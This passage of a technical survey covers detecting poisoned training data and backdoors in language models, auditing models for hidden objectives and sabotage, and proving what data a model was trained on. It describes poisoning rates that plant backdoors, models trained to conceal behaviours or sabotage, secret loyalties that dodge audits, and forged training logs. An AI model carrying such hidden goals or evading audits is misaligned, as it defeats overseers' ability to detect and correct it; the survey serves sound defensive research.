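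Text search misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the text-search tool OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another tool, because each new name split the matching passage in two.

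A text search also misses a phone number in a photograph of a shop sign, although a model trained on images might learn it. It can't find a fact that no single document states, either. Suppose one page names the chemistry teacher at a village school, and another says that the school's only chemistry teacher was treated for depression. A search for her name alongside the illness finds nothing, but a model trained on both pages might link her to it.

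In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a model learned a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its training data, after researchers added specially constructed text that made up less than 0.005% of that data. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the technique for other purposes.

### How rare a poisoned document can be

An auditor looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know what string to search for, and poisoned documents can be extremely rare. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The table shows what share of three corpora those tokens would make up. The first two corpora are from their experiments, and the third is the OLMo 2 corpus, on which nobody has tested the attack.

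| Corpus | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| For a model with 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035%, or 1 token in 29,000 |
| For a model with 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016%, or 1 token in 620,000 |
| OLMo 2 | 4.6 trillion | 0.000009%, or 1 token in 11 million |

An auditor would have to sample about 38 million documents at random from the OLMo 2 corpus to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would then have to recognise it.

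Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But they planted simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish, and did not test whether a backdoor from the original corpus survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this on agents that run commands on a user's computer. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and did all the later training on clean data. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the finished agent with 4 billion weights ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for 0.6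 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Some attacks on the largest model still succeeded when the poison was 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

The poisoned models were as capable as clean ones and almost never ran the command without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have exposed them.

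Developers already filter web text before training on it, but they do so to remove low-quality pages rather than poisoned ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, then ran the copies through a standard filtering process. Of the pages whose poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters rejected most pages of both kinds but did little to separate them. Only 3.4% of web pages had comments, so an attacker who tried pages at random would get poison into the final corpus from about 0.13% of them.

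Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Clean fine-tuning removed more of this bias from larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for larger models. The two studies used different kinds of poison and different later training, so it is unclear whether a larger model generally helps the attacker.

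### Detecting poison by its effect on a model

An auditor can also look for training examples that affect a model in an unusual way, rather than searching for a string. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, does this for image classifiers. It trains a model on the suspect data and records the model's internal activity on every picture with a given label. It then finds the direction in which this activity varies most and flags the pictures that lie furthest along it. If the trigger strongly affects the activity, the poisoned pictures will be at one end.

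This works only if there is enough poison to affect the overall variation. Suppose the poisoned examples lie 10 units from the clean ones in some direction, and the ordinary variance in every direction is 1. The poison then adds a variance of

share of poison × (1 − share of poison) × 10²

This is 9 when 10% of the examples are poisoned, so the direction stands out, but it is about 0.000008 when 250 of 3.2 billion documents are poisoned, so the direction looks like any other.

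Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid the problem by scoring each example separately. For each one, their program calculates how training on it would change the last layer of a language model. It finds the strengths of the 16 main directions of that change, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and near 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. Zhao and colleagues explain this by saying that such examples have to teach both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response. The LoRA scanner described earlier looks for the opposite pattern, a change concentrated in few directions, but it measures the total effect of training rather than the effect of one example.

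Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of each of four question-answering datasets in four ways. Their method flagged every poisoned example, and models trained on the filtered data had no working backdoor in any of the 16 cases. However, their scores for one dataset imply that only 54% to 58% of the flagged examples were poisoned, so the method also discarded 8% to 10% of that dataset's clean examples.

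Scoring an example took 20 to 50 milliseconds. At that speed, one processor would need two to five years to score the 3.2 billion documents in the OLMo 2 corpus, and 1,000 processors would need less than two days, although long documents would take longer. False alarms would be a bigger obstacle. At a rate of 9%, the program would flag about 280 million documents, of which at most 250 would be poisoned. A developer might accept losing that much text, but no auditor could read it all to find out whether an attack had occurred.

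The method might not work on such a corpus, because Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning data with 1% to 90% poison, and every poisoned example ended with the same suspicious link. The method normally sets its threshold at the gap between a group of low scores and a group of high ones. 250 poisoned documents among billions would not form a visible second group, so the program would use a fixed threshold of 0.7 instead.

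Other poisoned examples look harmless. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a fine-tuning data attack that survived eleven data-level defences, including spectral signatures, rewriting every example, and a language model told exactly how the attack worked. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, so it should be harder to carry out in a large web corpus than the attacks of Souly and colleagues.

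Rewriting works better against some other attacks. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite the training text removed strings meant to trigger gibberish but left about two-thirds of the false claims.

Poisoned documents usually contain the trigger, which an auditor who finds them can test on the model. They also provide the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs to reconstruct a triggering rule.

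### Tracing behaviour back to documents

An auditor who has seen a model misbehave may want to know which documents are responsible. The direct test is to retrain the model without each document in turn, but this would take a separate training run for every document. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the usual substitute, influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight.

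The calculation resembles the Newton step that Guo and colleagues used for unlearning. To estimate the weights after removing an example,

new weights ≈ old weights + slope of the example's loss / curvature of the total loss

In the earlier example, a model with one weight learned the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. At 5, the slope of the loss for the 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the curvature of the total loss is 6. The influence-function estimate of the weight without the 9 is 5 − 8/6, or about 3.67, while retraining would give 3. The Newton step gave 3 because it used the curvature of the loss that remains after the deletion. Influence functions use the original curvature for every example, which saves computation but makes the estimate less exact. Here the estimated effects of all three examples are a third too small, but their order is correct, with the 9 first, then the 2, then the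 4.

The final step is to work out how the change in the weights would affect the output the auditor cares about. In this model the output is the weight itself, so removing the 9 would lower the output by an estimated 1.33.

For a large network, the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large to store. Each document also has a slope, with one number per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights and the 3.2 billion documents of OLMo 2, the slopes alone would fill about 90 million terabytes at four bytes per number. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for corpora of trillions of tokens, which is why OLMoTrace matches words instead. Newer methods approximate the matrix and compress the slopes, and researchers have applied them to the original training data of language models.

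Researchers can test such methods on facts with known sources. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which the testers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and select the questions that the model answers correctly only after fine-tuning. A good method should trace each of these answers to the abstracts that state the fact.

Results on original training data are less reassuring. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations had not checked whether the highest-scoring documents had the property in question. It found that these documents were relevant on average but did not always have that property. How often they did depended on the behaviour, the size of the model and the approximation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting examples. An influence score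 is therefore a reason to look at a document, but the auditor still has to test whether removing it changes the behaviour.

A single document's score can also be misleading when many documents contain the same information, as with the minister's birthplace. Each page has almost no influence by itself, but together they account for the answer.

Influence functions also need a behaviour to trace, so they can help explain a backdoor that someone has already triggered but cannot find one that has never been triggered.

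### Filtering before training

A developer with the corpus can remove unwanted text before training, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full corpus and some on filtered versions.

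The filter has two stages. The first passes any document with fewer than two terms from a list of technical terms that a language model drew from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents passed. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents selects which of the rest to remove. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the main corpus.

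Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, less than 1% of the computation used in training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability.

Testing what the models knew about biology was harder, because some WMDP questions can be guessed from their answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest of the four options is right 46% of the time, so a model can score well above 25% without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

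They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, is applied after training and scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject.

| What the attacker does | Filtered model | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on text about the subject | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Gave way much sooner |
| Trains the model on unrelated Wikipedia text | Knowledge of the subject did not increase | Knowledge soon returned |
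| Puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Used the passage to answer | Mostly failed to answer |
| Trains the model on the subject and supplies the passage | Answered | Answered |

The filtered model's resistance to further training was more than ten times that of the methods applied afterwards. This fits the earlier evidence that unlearning often leaves information in the weights, while a model that never saw the text has to learn it from scratch. But the filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a web search. Combining the two methods covered more attacks than either alone, but no combination stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied a passage in the prompt.

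O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

Their models were weak by the standards of the time. The unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so the experiment does not show what a much larger model could work out from the biology left in the training data. Filtering also requires that the developer can describe what to remove. That is possible for a subject with its own vocabulary, but harder for poison written as ordinary prose.

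Filtering out unwanted text takes little compute if it is done before training. A developer who finds the text later has to retrain the whole model, unless the original training confined each document to a small part of the model, as in SISA.

### Audits with and without the data

In Anthropic's exercise, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and only the team without the training data failed to find it. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one.

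Human exercises of this kind are hard to repeat. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* notes that auditors who have taken part once know the answer, that auditors vary in skill, and that experts are hard to recruit. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the exercise's model with its training datasets, so that other researchers can test their methods on it.

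Another answer is to replace the human teams with an AI agent. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. All the tools operated on the model rather than its training data.

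The agent, which had ten guesses per investigation, succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time where they had used documents describing the behaviour, but it was little better than ordinary conversation where they had used example conversations and then trained the model hard to keep the secret.

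In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a better result on an easier problem. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly, but the agent's own report identified only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the agent lost clear evidence from individual conversations when it summarised thousands of them. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the test gives little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that was.

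In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) compared auditing a model with reading its training data. They fine-tuned models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. They tried five ways of getting each model to reveal this, such as asking it directly or writing the start of its answer. None of the roughly 3,150 attempts succeeded when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the success rate of each method ranged from 0% to 17%.

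In the other approach, a language model read 100 random conversations from the training data and rated how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated 5 were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one such conversation is enough to start an investigation.

The numbers are small, and the poison was easy to recognise because the conversations openly encouraged violence. Draganov and colleagues' poison would probably have gone undetected. The method also relies on poison being common. If 250 of the 3.2 billion documents in the OLMo 2 corpus were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would include one about once in 127,000 tries, so the language model would have to read far more of the corpus.

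### A missing or incomplete corpus

Few auditors can use these methods on the most widely used models, because developers seldom publish their training data. Liu and colleagues could build OLMoTrace for OLMo 2 because its developers had released all the training data. Several leading companies have mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how, or how well the filter worked. A company may also have legal reasons to keep its corpus private, and the search tools can expose personal information and copyrighted text to their users.

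An auditor needs the data from every stage of training, not just the web text. The examples that turned OLMo 2 into an assistant contain 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.03% of its training data, but Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator planted the "SUDO" backdoor at this stage in a different model.

An auditor who receives a training corpus also needs evidence that the model was trained on that corpus and nothing else. A developer who wanted to hide poisoned documents could delete them from the auditor's copy, and no search of that copy would find them. The deletion could be small, since the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues amount to about two megabytes of text.

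## Can a developer prove which data a model was trained on?

An auditor can't tell from the finished weights whether the developer handed over the real training corpus, because different data can lead to the same weights. The developer can instead keep records of the training process as it happens and let someone else check them afterwards.

### Repeating some of the steps

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scheme for settling disputes over stolen models, in which the real owner can show the work that produced the weights. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every k steps, and logs the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. A hash is a short number computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same number.

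A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k training steps on the listed examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log. The verifier also checks the start of the run. Random starting weights must pass a statistical test, and an existing model used as the starting point needs its own log.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as training, so the verifier repeats only a sample. If 50 of a log's 1,000 segments are false, repeating 59 segments chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 5.9%, and reaching 95% would take 950 checks. Jia and colleagues therefore have the verifier check the largest changes in the weights, because honest steps tend to be small and a forged log is likely to contain jumps.

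When a verifier repeats the logged training steps, it rarely gets exactly the same weights, because processors round after each addition and may add the same numbers in a different order. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The verifier therefore has to accept any weights within some distance of the logged ones.

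A forger can use this tolerance by inventing checkpoints so close together that each passes as the result of honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, describe an earlier attack that relied on a tolerance of 10% after 100 steps and failed when the verifier repeated shorter stretches of training. Their own attacks worked under many settings and took much less computation than earlier ones. They also found that when a verifier checks only some of the steps, an attacker can influence which ones. The researchers, who included most of the scheme's inventors, concluded that nobody can make the scheme provably robust without a better theory of how neural networks train.

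Another approach, from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), is to remove the noise by training at higher precision than the final model needs, rounding the intermediate results, and having the trainer share some rounding decisions with the verifier. With this method, three types of Nvidia processor produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million.

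Larger models need many processors working together. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that making training exactly repeatable added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-weight model on eight processors of the same type. But for one common way of splitting a large model across processors, the existing repeatable settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

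### Testing checkpoints for what they remember

Proof of learning only has to catch forgers who want to use less computing power than the original training required. A developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to use more. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof of training data. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The protocol should expose a false transcript regardless of how much computing power the forger used, within feasible limits.

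Their main test uses the fact that a language model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on. For each passage, the verifier computes

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

This value jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage and then slowly falls. Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The verifier can test just 1% of the passages, which adds about 1.3% to the computation used in training.

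The test detects when a developer claims to have used data but skipped it, because the model's memorization of those passages doesn't jump. It also detects invented checkpoints that lie on a straight line between two real ones. If a developer joins the first half of one run to the second half of another, the test detects this because the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data.

A second safeguard requires the developer to compute the random seed for the starting weights and data order from hashes of the whole dataset. Changing one character in the dataset gives a completely different order, so a forger can't pick batches that steer the weights towards a chosen target. This prevents the batch substitution that Thudi and colleagues used to make one set of weights fit two different datasets.

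The memorisation test fails when a developer trains on extra data and leaves it out of the transcript, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. The extra data may still cause an unusually large change in the weights. Choi and colleagues detected such a change when they added 5% of computer code to one segment of web text, and repeating the segment confirmed it. But a segment in their experiment had about 490 million tokens, and Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would make up less than 0.1% of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small amounts of copyrighted text. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the data don't exist before training starts.

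### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes it harder to train on undeclared data. A program running alongside training records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, together with hashes of the batch. The fingerprint after one step has to match the one before the next, so a developer cannot insert an extra update between two recorded steps. The program also repeats a random 1% of the steps during training, while the weights it needs are still in memory. For a model with 2 billion weights on two processors, training with this program took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

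The chance of catching undeclared data depends on how many training steps use it. If a developer spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps, repeating a random 1% of the steps would catch at least one document about 92% of the time. If all 250 went into a single step, the chance would be 1%. They would fit in one of the 491,520-token batches in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. A backdoor planted in one step might not survive the rest of training, but Liu and Sharma did not test this, since they spread all their attacks evenly over the run.

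The recording program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code or change it. A regulator who suspects a developer of deliberate fraud might not accept that assumption. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces the assumption with a cryptographic proof, but they used the scrambled program to make the system fast enough.

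### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as one showing that the developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset. The developer commits to a dataset by publishing a short fingerprint of it, and cannot substitute other data afterwards. The verifier never sees the data or the weights.

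The proof system turns every multiplication and addition in training into equations between whole numbers. Checking each equation would take as long as training, so the verifier checks random combinations of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains sumcheck, the standard method for checking that a long list of numbers adds up to a claimed total. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer's answer halves the problem, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. A false total almost certainly leads to a contradiction.

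Unlike spot checks, such a proof can cover every step, so a developer can't gain by hiding poison in only one of them. The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs in under a second per step for a network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, a 2024 system tested on an image classifier of similar size. Kaizen's proof for each step also certifies the proof for the previous one. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that this technique keeps the final proof the same size however long the run.

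The largest models with proofs of training steps have 13 billion weights, but the proofs cover only the training of LoRA adapters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved all the calculations in such steps, including the update to the adapter. According to Xia and colleagues, a proof takes two to four minutes per step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes per proof, 1,000 steps that run in about four minutes would take nearly three days to prove.

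Such proofs are far from practical for training a leading model from scratch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that the proofs would multiply the computation by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a month-long training run on the same machines would take about 42,000 years.

The proofs also use slightly different arithmetic from processors, because they require exact whole numbers. The developer therefore first rounds the model's values. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that such a proof doesn't directly show how close the output is to the exact answer. They designed proofs that let both the prover and the verifier round, and that almost always fail if the result is too far from the exact answer. Their work is theoretical, and they haven't applied it to training a network.

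Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen training steps, using the processors' own arithmetic. The developer would publish hashes of the data, the starting weights and some intermediate results, and the auditor's devices would record the traffic between machines. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs, and that a first version could be ready in about three years. They haven't built the system, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

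A developer can prove something weaker with less work. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights. An auditor could use this to check a model's loss on a person's record without seeing the weights, but the result is only a membership test, with the weaknesses described earlier.

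### Hardware that signs a record

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can sign a statement of which program ran there and on which data, using a key that the manufacturer controls. A verifier can check the signature without repeating any training. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but the verifier must trust the manufacturer and the design of the isolated area.

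The developer also has physical possession of the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that current designs give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that these designs are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Governments that don't trust each other may not trust the same chip maker either. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years.

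Another option is to attach recording devices to the network cables between machines, so that the evidence doesn't come only from the developer's chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively proposes doing this and checking random samples of the recorded work on computers cut off from any network. If zero-knowledge proofs became practical, they would replace those computers.

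### Who chooses the random numbers?

Goldwasser and colleagues hid backdoors in a network's random starting numbers. A proof of training rules out such backdoors only if it also covers where those numbers came from. They suggest three remedies: the verifier supplies the numbers, the developer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as one of them is honest. These remedies work when the developer only provides computing power. They consider the problem much harder if the client also relies on the developer to design the training program.

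The statistical test in proof of learning can't detect this tampering, because no efficient test can tell the tampered numbers from random ones. Choi and colleagues' rule is stronger because it derives the starting weights from the dataset and a number of at most 32 bits that the developer chooses. The developer can try about 4.3 billion sets of starting weights for each dataset, and more by changing the data, but can't write a pattern into the weights directly. Finding one of Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden patterns by trial and error should be practically impossible.

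### Poisoned corpora and erasure requests

A proof that a developer used a particular corpus can be valid even if the corpus is poisoned, but it stops the developer from giving an auditor a copy with the poisoned documents removed. If someone discovers a trigger years later, an auditor can search the same corpus for it, provided the developer has kept the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then ask for the results of further calculations, which could in principle show whether the corpus contains a phone number without the auditor reading the corpus.

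For an erasure request, the developer would retrain without the person's records and prove that the new weights came from the remaining data. The proof needs a data order that the developer can't choose, to prevent Thudi and colleagues' forgery. The regulator then doesn't have to infer erasure from the model's answers or train hundreds of models for comparison. Liu and Sharma's system lets a verifier check whether a given text was in any recorded batch, and a negative result is as reliable as the record.

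Like any text search, this query can miss the same fact in another form. The proof must cover all training from the random starting weights, because a model fine-tuned without the person's records may have started from one trained on them. Text written by the old model could also bring the information back if the developer included it in the new corpus.

This is already feasible for some requests. If the records were used only to train an adapter for a public model of up to 13 billion weights, a company could retrain the adapter and prove 1,000 steps of the new run in about three days. If the records were in the original training data of a model that size, the company would have to retrain the whole model and rely on spot checks or trusted hardware.

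Whoever made the request also needs to know that the company is using the new model. Proofs of this are much closer to practical use. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that proves the outputs of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on one processor.
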